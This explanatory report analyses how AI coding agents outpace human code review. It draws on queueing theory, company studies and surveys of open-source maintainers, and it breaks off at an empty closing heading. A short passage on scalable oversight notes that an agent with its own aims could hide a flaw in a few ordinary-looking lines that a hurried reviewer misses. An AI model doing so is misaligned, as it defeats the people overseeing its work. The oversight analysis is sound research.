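# Human review capacity when AI agents produce more code changes than people can check

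## Pull requests, reviewers and the arithmetic of a growing queue

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and tests code over many steps and can submit the result to a software project by itself. It usually does so through a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that must be approved before it is merged into the project's main code. Review capacity is the number of changes that the available people can check in a given time at a given level of care. Agents can multiply the number of pull requests within months, but review capacity grows slowly because it depends on people who know the code. The resulting overload appears as a longer queue, tired and hasty checking, a stream of permission prompts, and a working day with less of what programmers enjoy. Software offers the most detailed records of these problems because code-hosting platforms log who made each submission, comment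 and approval, and when.

### From task to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop learns that the checkout page rejects valid postcodes from Northern Ireland. She asks an AI agent, in two sentences, to fix the fault. The agent searches the repository (where the project's code and its history are stored), finds the function that validates addresses, edits it, adds a test with a few Northern Irish postcodes, and runs the tests on its own copy of the code. Then it uploads its commits (saved sets of changes) and opens a pull request with a title and a short summary. Earlier AI assistants mostly completed lines or spotted errors while a person did the rest. Kumari writes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that newer agents work across several files and submit code for review with less human intervention. The same developer can therefore have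 one agent fixing the postcode fault, another building a new feature and a third checking existing code.

Each change then goes through continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests it before the project accepts it. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists typical checks, including a search for leftover to-do notes, a pass for consistent formatting, and tests of whether the new code breaks existing functions or connected services. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned company that runs the largest code-hosting platform, named a dozen systems that one pull request can touch. They include storage, search, notifications, permissions and branch protection, the rules a project places on its main code, such as a required approval from someone other than the author.

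If a check fails, the agent can read the error and try again before any person has looked. Once the checks pass, a reviewer opens a page that shows the deleted and added lines and has to work out whether the change does what the task asked, whether it harms something that no test covers, and whether the team wants it at all. In the postcode case, all the tests might pass even though the agent loosened the rule so far that the page now accepts any seven characters. The agent's new tests contain only valid postcodes, so none would fail. A reviewer who notices this comments to ask for a revision. The agent revises, the checks run again, the reviewer approves, and somebody merges the change.

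### Why a person reads the change

Review exists partly to find defects that tests miss. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, but an experienced colleague may remember a related outage or know that another team's software depends on the behaviour being changed.

Code review also spreads knowledge of the code. After a review, at least one person besides the author has read the change, which matters if it fails while the author is away. Agents affect this purpose more than they affect the search for defects. Two people understand a change when one writes it and the other reviews it, but the reviewer may be the only person who reads a change written by an agent. If the reviewer skims it, no one will have read it fully.

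The remaining purpose of review is to make a named person answerable for the change. An approval records whom a manager, an auditor or an injured customer can question afterwards. An agent cannot be answerable in this way, so responsibility falls on whoever set the task or approved the result. If the same person did both, no second person has checked the change, even though the log still shows an author and an approver.

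Under pressure, a team can meet one of these purposes without meeting the others. A program that found every defect would not improve the team's knowledge of its own code. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it is still on record as having approved it, but cannot explain it.

### The volume in 2026

Developers on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, about 3.5 million a day, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese trade-press account of the platform's annual report. That is about 108 million a month, two and a half times the average of 43.2 million in the previous edition, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). Most of the rise came late. The company's chart of monthly merges peaked at 90 million in the spring of 2026, and by September, Kumari reported, merges ran at nearly four times their level of a year earlier.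 The share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September, when agents started 110 million of them. GitHub, which sells a coding agent, reported all of these figures itself, and outsiders cannot recount its private projects. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an independent tracker, found agents' marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September. That is lower than GitHub's September share but of the same order, and the tracker misses any agent's work that carries no mark.

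The figure of 1.3 billion merges is not a count of human reviews, because many projects have a single owner who approves his or her own changes. About 55% of all commits since June went into newly created repositories, as @IT reported, and a new repository often has no second person to review changes. There is also no worldwide shortage of people who can read code. GitHub counts more than 225 million developers, or about 64 for each of the 3.5 million merges a day, although many of those accounts are surely idle. Overload is local because some changes need specific reviewers. A change to a payment system, for example, can go only to the few people who understand that system, and their number doesn't grow when agents start submitting code.

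A company can buy more processors to handle the new code, but training reviewers who know its codebase takes months or years. According to Kumari, GitHub added 4 million processor cores in 2026 to store and test the new code, and its automation service ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times the count a year earlier.

### Utilisation and waiting time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a modest rise in arrivals can cause a large rise in delay. Utilisation is arrivals divided by capacity, both over the same period. At a utilisation of 0.8 the reviewers are busy four-fifths of the time they have set aside for review. For the simplest kind of queue, the mean time that a change spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

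mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

This formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of one another, that review times vary randomly around a fixed average (with an exponential distribution, in the standard version), and that one server handles everything in turn. It holds only while the arrival rate stays below capacity. The delay depends on the gap between the two, and grows without limit as that gap shrinks towards zero.

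For example, if five reviewers each spend two hours a day on review, they have 600 minutes a day between them. At 30 minutes per change, that is enough for 20 changes a day.

| Arrivals a day | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Changes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | a quarter of a day | 4 on average |
| 18 | 0.90 | half a day | 9 on average |
| 19 | 0.95 | one day | 19 on average |
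| 32 | 1.60 | no stable value | 12 more every day |

Increasing arrivals from 16 to 19, a rise of less than a fifth, makes the delay four times as long. The last column follows from Little's law, which states that the average number of items in a stable system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each item spends there. Treating five people as one fast reviewer makes the team look slightly faster than it is. A model with five separate reviewers gives a delay of about 0.39 of a day at 16 arrivals and 1.13 days at 19. Both delays are longer than in the single-reviewer model, but the increase between them is about the same.

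At 32 arrivals a day, twice the comfortable level, the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 12 changes a day and reaches 240 after 20 working days. If the team takes changes in order, one that arrives then will wait 12 working days for review. The same five people could keep up within the same hours only by spending less than 19 minutes on each change (600 minutes divided by 32 changes is 18.75).

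Real queues are worse than the table suggests. The example allows half an hour for all the reviewing that one change needs. Suppose instead that half an hour covers a single reading, and that one reading in four ends with a request for revision. Each change then needs 1.33 readings on average, so 16 arrivals a day require 21.3 readings, which is more than the team's daily capacity of 20. Agents also produce changes at weekends, when volume for the agents that Amplifying tracks is only 2.1% lower than on weekdays. If the team's agents produced 16 changes every day of the week, the team would receive 112 a week but could review only 100. Half an hour may also be too little for an agent's change. @IT reported that about 87% of the pull requests that agents start touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Changes to more files aren't necessarily more difficult, but they give a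 reviewer more places to look.

### Five responses

For a team to keep up, the work that arrives must fit into the time available:

arrivals × minutes per change < reviewers × minutes each gives to review

When agents create more review work than reviewers have time for, a team has five options. It can accept longer waits, spend less time checking each change, add reviewers or reviewing hours, limit the number of changes submitted, or automate part of the review. Other measures, such as better tools or stricter coding rules, are versions or combinations of these.

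Waiting longer needs no decision, which is probably why teams fall into it. It also creates work, because other people change the main code while a pull request sits in the queue. The proposed change may then no longer fit, and somebody has to rework it and run the checks again. A backlog like the one in the example would lower the share of pull requests merged within two weeks, but GitHub-wide figures show no large drop. According to @IT, that share rose from 83% in February 2026 to 90% in September among pull requests with an agent's involvement, and stayed at about 86% for the rest. Either reviewers kept pace, or they read less closely, or the growth came mostly in projects where nobody but the author had to approve. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the merge rate alone cannot separate them.

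Reduced checking is harder to notice than delay. If the five reviewers halve their time to 15 minutes a change, capacity rises to 40 a day, and at 32 arrivals a day the mean time in the system drops to an eighth of a day. On any chart of waiting times, the team now performs better than it did before the agents came. The harm appears weeks later as defects or code that nobody can explain, and by then it is difficult to trace to a hurried review. Reviewers may do this without intending to, since a person with six changes waiting reads each a little faster and approves some without a written comment.

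Reviewers can check a smaller change in less time without being less careful. On 30 July 2026, GitHub released a preview of "stacked pull requests", which let authors split a large change into pieces for review in sequence. @IT reported that more than 264,000 people had used the feature by September. Splitting also adds pull requests to the queue, so it helps only if reviewing all the pieces takes less time than reviewing the whole change would have.

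Going from five reviewers to nine on the same terms would raise capacity to 36 and bring the delay at 32 arrivals back to a quarter of a day. But new reviewers read slowly and miss things until they know the code, and for some time they need help from the people who are already short of time. The original five could instead each give more time, though they would need three hours and 12 minutes a day just to match arrivals. Some of that time should be available, since developers who use agents to write code write less themselves. Companies' records of reviewer load would show whether those hours have gone into review.

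A company can set rules that limit how many changes reach its reviewers. It might cap the number of open pull requests per developer, or require developers to read their own agents' work before they submit it. The second rule moves checking earlier and assigns it to the person who set the task. An open-source project has less control, because strangers can submit to it. Pushes and pull requests from developers in one economy to public repositories in another grew by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*. Volunteers have no payroll for hiring more reviewers, so limiting submissions is often the easiest response. In either setting, a cap on quantity turns away good changes along with bad ones unless somebody looks at them first, which takes up reviewing time that is already scarce.

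Automating review means using an AI reviewer, a system that reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or objects. If it decided half of the 32 daily changes alone, people would again have 16 a day to review. It would have to decide at least 37.5% of the changes to stop the backlog from growing. A team can also have the AI reviewer comment on every change first and leave the decision to a person. This saves time only if the person can rely on the comments without redoing the work. Finding defects is the purpose of review most open to automation. An AI reviewer's approval does not teach colleagues how the code works or make any person accountable for the result.

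One response to a growing queue can also lead to another. If a team doesn't choose any, changes wait, which annoys everyone who needs them merged. The quickest way for a reviewer to relieve that pressure is to read faster, so a stable queue is weak evidence of adequate review.

### Code review as scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep human supervision of AI reliable as AI output grows in volume and difficulty. People need to tell good output from bad and act on the difference, even though they have limited time and are sometimes less skilled at the task than the AI system.

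Code review is an everyday example of the problem of human oversight of AI. An AI system produces consequential work, a person has real authority to reject it, and there is more work than that person can examine in full. The work also gets harder to judge as its volume grows. A fix to one postcode rule is easy to assess, but a redesign across forty files may take longer to understand than the reviewer has. A faulty change tends to cause a failure that engineers can trace to a particular approval, so researchers can compare what reviewers accepted with what later went wrong.

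Software is in some respects easier to oversee than other agent work. Tests can catch some faults before a person looks at a change, and a team can usually reverse a bad merge within minutes. Someone who supervises an agent that sends emails or moves money often has neither advantage, so oversight methods that depend on quick tests or easy reversal will not carry over to that work unchanged. Code review is harder in one respect, because an attacker, or an agent with aims of its own, can hide a flaw in a few ordinary-looking lines, and a reviewer who has 18 minutes for the whole change must find it.

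## What happened to code review in companies that adopted coding agents

One software company kept changes moving by having people read fewer of them when coding agents filled its review queue. In a sample of more than 700 companies, changes took about 50% longer to reach the main code. Researchers reported both findings in 2026, using records from the companies' own systems. A third team tracked the gains from AI from lines of code to released software, and its figures are relevant to whether review is the bottleneck.

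### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses, employs several hundred engineers, and paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

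In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month at the start of 2025. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before she started using AI and 26 afterwards, while colleagues whose AI use did not change went from 20 to 22 over the same months. Her output rose by 6 and theirs by 2, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 4 pull requests a month. The method is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, and the researchers compared each person's output before and after their own start date. The main sample had 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

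The estimate is causal only if adopters' output would have followed the same trend as everyone else's without AI. Adopters' output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption, but some engineers could still have started using AI and working more ambitiously in the same month.

After removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues found that a developer's output jumped by about 12% when they started using AI. Output rose further with heavier use, reaching 1.46 times the old level at the usage of April 2026. Two stricter estimators, which never use earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones, gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these estimators understate a gain that builds up over time. AI probably raised output at this company,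 but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The researchers did not apply this method to the review findings because the whole company changed its review practices together, which left no unaffected group for comparison. They instead report descriptive trends in review as agents' work came in, and other changes at the company may have contributed to those trends.

### Fewer changes with a human reader

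The monthly number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI work.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, which He and colleagues define as those that include a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Silent approvals, which have no such comment, stayed at around half.

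Percentages of a fast-growing total can mislead, so it helps to convert them into counts. For every 100 pull requests that the company handled at the start, it handled 310 at the end:

| Deepest human review | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

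The company's engineers did a larger amount of careful review in 2026 than before it adopted agents, if written comments are a fair sign of care, but not nearly enough to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew fastest, and their share rose from about one in nine to almost one in three. The percentages imply that an AI system was the only reviewer of at least 16% of all pull requests, and that up to 16% were not reviewed by a person or an AI.

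Waiting times fell in early 2026 because a smaller share of changes went through careful review, and late in the period the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first commit to its merge or closure. The 90th percentile rose through 2025 to a peak near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. Among pull requests with a substantive review, it peaked near 114 hours and remained around 73 hours in 2026, above its earlier level of about 63.

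The researchers also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand the code, or the labelled changes may have been harder for reasons other than size. The company applied the label by its own convention, so this comparison is only a correlation.

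### Longer waits at more than 700 companies

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied a much wider group. According to UA.News' *Study*, their data covered 300 million work events, such as commits and pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering managers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton combined direct measures of AI use with GitHub activity to work out when each company adopted AI tools. They then ran a company-level difference-in-differences analysis of companies that adopted at different times, estimating the effects of code-completing assistants and agents separately.

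After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers wrote or received 35% more comments per request, and the share of requests sent back for changes almost doubled. Companies responded by increasing the proportion of employees who reviewed code by 14%. Total employment did not change significantly.

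Pull requests arrived 23% more often and stayed open 49% longer, so by Little's law about 83% more of them were open at any moment. Developers had more unfinished work to keep track of, and more of it could go out of date while it waited.

Project-tracking systems such as Jira showed no statistically significant increase in the number of tasks or features the companies completed, though a modest rise is possible. UA.News reports that the tasks did not become larger or more complex, so a change in the tasks does not explain the result. Agents were also new to most of these companies. Although 95% had adopted them by March 2026, many were still adjusting how and when to use them, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

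Companies choose when to adopt agents, which weakens the causal claim, just as developers' choices did in the study of a single company. A firm might introduce agents at the start of a difficult project that would have lengthened reviews anyway. The direction of the effect is also less certain than one would conclude from the 49% figure alone, because Jellyfish had earlier described the opposite trend. When it announced a preliminary version of the Harvard research, which covered 500 companies, it wrote that cycle times were getting shorter. It made a similar claim in *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, which covers 13 weeks of data from November 2025 to January 2026.

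Differences in measurement may explain the conflict. "Cycle time" often includes the time spent writing the code, which AI shortens, whereas the 49% figure covers only the time after submission. In the single-company study, AI-authored pull requests took slightly less time before submission and more time after it. The earlier Jellyfish statements also covered AI tools in general, while the 49% figure applies to agents.

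Faros AI, a competing vendor of engineering analytics, has figures closer to the later Harvard result. In its 2025 analysis of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time was 91% longer. Both vendors' figures are weak support for either side, because neither set comes from a controlled comparison and both vendors profit when managers believe they need better measurements.

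### Does each reviewer have a fixed capacity?

At the company that set out to double its output, the number of substantive reviews grew 1.7-fold, close to the 1.5-fold growth in reviewers. On average, each reviewer commented on only about 11% more pull requests, although the load per reviewer had doubled. According to He and colleagues, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. One possible explanation is that each person can do only so much careful review, and any further pull requests get a quick approval or no human reading.

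The amount of careful review followed the number of reviewers far more closely than the number of changes, even when growth is measured from a different starting point. At the peak before the mandate, about 48% of merged pull requests got a substantive review. From that peak, the number of substantive reviews grew about 1.4 times, which works out to slightly fewer per person than before.

Chen and Stratton's figures allow a rougher check. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, the total number of comments rose by about 66%. Divided among 14% more reviewers, that is about 46% more comments per reviewer, which would be strong evidence that review capacity isn't fixed if people had written them all. But AI reviewers produced 23.3% of review comments by March 2026, and if the total includes these, human comments per reviewer rose by only about 12%. This assumes that AI systems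 wrote almost no comments before the companies adopted agents, and that the size of the workforce stayed the same. The result is close to the 11% from the single company, though that figure counts pull requests with comments rather than individual comments.

Still, an engineer is mentally capable of more than three commented reviews a month. The same developers' code output doubled while their active days rose only from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, so they may have had no more time for careful review than before. AI reviewers may also have made some of the comments that people used to make, so a person who agreed had nothing to write.

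Counting comments is also a crude way to measure attention, because a reviewer can study a change for an hour and approve it without comment, or write "nice work" after a glance. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who read three pull requests of that size in full would have covered about 74% more code than before.

The evidence fits a fixed amount of time for reviewing better than a fixed mental limit, although it cannot exclude either. The difference matters because a company can give reviewers more time by relieving them of other work. Comparing the same reviewers in busy and quiet months would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they completed about the same number of reviews with comments even when they had little code of their own to write, a mental limit would become more plausible.

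### Why one company read less and others waited longer

The two studies describe very different amounts of pressure on reviewers. The figures for pull requests per reviewer in the Harvard sample are calculated from the two rows above them.

| | Single company | Harvard sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times | 1.23 times |
| People who review | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times | about 1.08 times |
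| AI's part in review | 84% of pull requests | 23% of comments |
| Waiting time | rose in 2025, then fell | 49% longer on average |

Each reviewer in the Harvard sample had only about 8% more pull requests. That increase alone probably does not explain a delay of 49%, unless the teams were already close to their limit. The work per request grew more. More comments and nearly twice as many returned requests mean more rereading, and each return adds the time the author or agent takes to respond. These companies seem to have kept or even tightened their standards and accepted the delay.

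The same policy would have required far more work from reviewers at the single company, where each would have had to comment on about twice as many pull requests to keep 39% of a tripled volume under substantive review. The chief technology officer had also set a public deadline. The chosen measure counted only merged pull requests, so a longer wait would have looked like failure, and a silent approval counted as much as a careful review. AI reviewers and automatic approval gave the company a way to avoid the wait.

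Timing may also explain part of the contrast. Waits at the single company lengthened throughout 2025 and fell only later, as more changes bypassed careful review. Many companies in the Harvard sample may still have been at the earlier stage when the data ended in March 2026. If so, their waits will shorten and their substantive reviews will become rarer as they automate. An average over 700 companies could also hide some where this has already happened.

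By March 2026, 80% of the Harvard companies used an AI review tool, so having one is evidently not enough to shorten the queue. Press accounts disagree about how deeply these tools were involved. Infobae reports that AI agents took part in reviewing 10.8% of pull requests, but UA.News describes the same 10.8% as requests for which agents were responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 82% of 2,590 survey respondents had used AI for review. The researchers compared respondents' use of these tools with their difficulty handling review volume, and the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. The survey does not show that the tools are no help, because people with the heaviest loads might use them most.

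### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverted, meaning undone by a later change, declined slightly across the company that He and colleagues studied, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. A rise would be expected if thinner review had let many more faults through. The researchers also checked whether developers who made AI-labelled changes had to repair them soon afterwards. Within seven days, these developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository. They were also more likely, by almost the same amount, to open a new feature there, so they were busier in general, with no sign of extra repair work.

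A University of Chicago study of different companies had a similar result. LeadDev reports that firms that made Cursor's coding agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, and their rates of reverts and fixes did not get worse. Together these findings are good evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures, because a change that broke the login page, for example, would probably be reverted within hours, whether or not anyone had read it beforehand.

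Revert rates are a poorer measure of less obvious faults, because somebody has to notice a problem before the change is reverted. Suppose 2% of changes are harmful and engineers find and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 1%. If the harmful share doubles to 4% and engineers find only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, but the harmful changes left in the code have risen from 1% of all changes to 3%. This could happen in a company where fewer people read the code, since they would be less likely to recognise a fault when its effects appeared. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may not show up for months, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out such problems.

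Engineers can also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, which may be quicker with an agent. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all types. These fixes might address old bugs that developers finally had time for, or new ones that the agents introduced. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to distinguish the two.

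Finally, even if the rate of incidents per change stays constant, more changes mean more incidents. If 1% of changes are reverts and the number of changes triples, so does the number of reverts. In the Faros AI figures in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, teams that used AI heavily had 9% more bugs but merged 98% more pull requests, so their bugs per pull request were about 45% lower. The lower rate does little for users of the software, because they are affected by the total number of bugs.

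### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, measures how much of the extra code becomes released software. It combines the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compares adopters with similar developers around the time of adoption. The data cover autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write and edit alongside the person; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task.

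*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents included as well. With all three, the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. IT Brew gives the figures for interactive agents as 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

With interactive agents, most of the increase in output disappears before a reviewer sees anything. Lines of code grew to 8.4 times their previous level and pull requests to 1.65 times, so about five times as many lines were written per pull request. Some of those lines were drafts that the developer threw away, and some were probably unnecessary. The drop from pull requests to releases is much smaller, from 1.65 times to 1.2 times. Review can account only for this later drop, although larger pull requests do make reviewing harder.

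Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an economic model in which people still have to review what AI produces. Its central number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as code, can make up for a shortage of another, such as human work. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. The scale runs from zero, where the inputs work only in fixed proportions and extra code is useless without extra human work, to infinity, where code could replace the human work completely.

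A small example shows what 0.25 implies. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other human work, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Both start at 1. In the standard formula with equal weights on the two, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, so that

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and the other work stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Other elasticities would give very different results from the same increase:

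| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output from 180% more coding |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.25 | 24% |
| 1 | 67% |
| infinite | 90% |

The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the 24% gain happens to be close to the measured 30% rise in releases. With these weights, even unlimited code could raise output by at most 26%. Adding 14% more human work to the 180% more coding would raise the gain to 41%. When the elasticity is this low, a company that already has plenty of code gains more from an extra hour of the scarce human work than from another agent.

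In a blog review, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), one reader objected that the economists had imposed a neat "production hierarchy" on messy, non-linear work. The objection has some merit, since code that never reaches a release is not always waste. Developers write code to explore an idea, discard it and start again. The formula also combines every kind of human work into a single quantity, so a low elasticity indicates that people's work limits output, but not whether review is the work in shortest supply.

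### Is review the real bottleneck?

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for automating releases, has argued that the real constraint is batched releases, not review. Many companies collect merged changes and release them together on a schedule, so faster coding may only produce larger batches. The company has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because its product is meant to make frequent releases easier.

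Its explanation fits the release counts well. With interactive agents, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%, so the number of pull requests per release rose by about 38%. A team that releases monthly makes twelve releases a year however much code its developers write, so its users can receive more software even when the release count stays flat.

Batching explains the other results less well. Chen and Stratton measured the 49% delay up to the merge, before a change joins a batch for release. A release schedule could still slow merging, for instance if a team stops accepting changes while it prepares a release, but it would not cause reviewers to send back almost twice as many requests. Batching also does not readily explain why companies finished no more features. It delays each feature, but if developers completed more of them, the extra features would still appear in the count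 after a release or two. Batching would keep the total from rising only if something limited the size of each batch, such as the time available for testing it.

Data from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, also indicate that much of the congestion occurs before the merge. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites CircleCI's data on 28 million automated workflows. Activity was heavy on feature branches, where developers keep work in progress, and flat or declining on the main code. If scheduled releases were the biggest obstacle, changes would pile up after reaching the main code. But the data do not show whether the congestion comes from slow reviews, failed tests or abandoned experiments.

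O'Reilly argues more broadly against treating any single step as the bottleneck. It lists releases, product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, legal compliance and infrastructure as older constraints that faster coding does not relieve. It also quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

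Writing and testing code takes up roughly 25–35% of software development time, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*. If agents reduced that time to zero and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Even if review were instant, requirements, meetings and debugging would still take time.

Many of the developers in the study by Demirer and colleagues may also work on projects with no second person to review changes. If the gains shrink on those projects too, review by a second person cannot be the cause. Finding users is another limit, separate from review and release schedules. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers found more new apps but no matching rise in downloads or user reviews, and that they suggest much of the additional output is apps with few or no users.

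Review is therefore the best-supported explanation for slow merging in the Harvard sample, but it explains the lack of additional finished software less well. A possible test is the company that relaxed its review, which more than doubled its merged pull requests per engineer while people reviewed a shrinking share of them. If review had been the main obstacle to finished software, the company's customers should have received far more features in 2026 than in early 2025. The company's release records and issue tracker, which He and colleagues did not have, would show whether they did.

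## What happened to volunteer maintainers of open-source projects

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to use and copy, and most projects also let strangers propose changes. The maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, are often volunteers. Unlike company managers, they have no authority over the people whose agents submit changes. A stranger can paste a bug report into an agent and submit the patch within minutes, and a maintainer may need an evening to work out whether it is sound.

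### Private gain and shared cost

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the result as a tragedy of the commons. In the classic example, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each one gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass. In open source, the limited shared resource is the maintainers' attention, since any number of people can copy the code without using it up. A contributor whose patch is accepted gets a bug fixed, a bounty or a line on a CV, while the maintainers spend their time reading submissions.

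Suppose a contributor considers a merged change worth five hours of effort. If writing it takes two hours, submitting it makes sense only when the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If an agent writes it in three minutes, any chance above 1% is enough. If each submission takes half an hour to review, maintainers spend 75 minutes on review for each change they accept at a 40% acceptance rate, and 50 hours at 1%, even if every contributor is honest.

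Baltes and colleagues based the argument on 1,154 posts from Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News. In September 2025 they searched for the exact phrase "ai slop", a term for low-quality AI output that looks competent, takes little effort to make and comes in bulk. They sorted the posts into 15 themes with an AI system's help, and one researcher checked every label and changed 234 of them. The most common theme, found in 256 of the 978 labelled posts, was the incentives behind slop, such as bounties and public activity charts that reward quantity.

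People who were happy with AI contributions had little reason to use the phrase "ai slop", and the researchers dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts are therefore good evidence of what people complain about, but not of how common the problem is. Many posts also describe colleagues, whose employer could change the incentives, so the commons argument fits these cases less well than it fits volunteers.

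The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had sustained shared resources for generations, and one of her principles was a clear boundary around who may use the resource. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) turns her principles into proposals for software projects. A maintainer can set such a boundary more easily than a herder sharing a pasture can, because nobody can merge a change without the project's permission.

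### What maintainers say about the load

On 20 October 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, released a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. According to the Foundation's own summary, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality, AI-generated submissions. The estimate was 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In these large projects, burnout had replaced code quality as the main concern, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review. ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦”* reports that 59% of all maintainers, and 69% of those in large projects, had received more contributions since generative AI spread.

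Large projects have more people, but they are also better known, which probably attracts submissions faster than it attracts trusted reviewers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that AI slop was mostly reaching the most popular projects. Maintainers of smaller projects, with fewer people and less money, feared that it would reach them too.

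These percentages are estimates from memory that nobody checked against a sample of actual pull requests, and maintainers will remember a bogus patch that wasted their day better than routine ones. Respondents also had to guess which submissions came from AI. Descriptions of the measure vary too. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes it as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good code written by AI.

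The sample is another weakness. The Linux Foundation recruited readers of its June 2026 newsletter, and its invitation page offered a discount on the Foundation's training courses. Even a random sample of 234 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and a wider one for subgroups such as maintainers of large projects. The difference between 25% and 31% could be due to chance. The survey is stronger evidence that maintainers of large projects feel overloaded than of how much slop they receive.

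Contributors gave a more reassuring account. According to Carter, 61% said they review AI-assisted code line by line and test it fully before submitting, and only 5% admitted to little or no checking. People who volunteer for a 15-minute survey may be more careful than average. But both accounts could be true, because an agent lets a careless person submit far more changes than a careful one. If 5% of contributors are careless and each submits ten times as many changes as the others, they account for about a third of all submissions.

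### What GitHub's public records show

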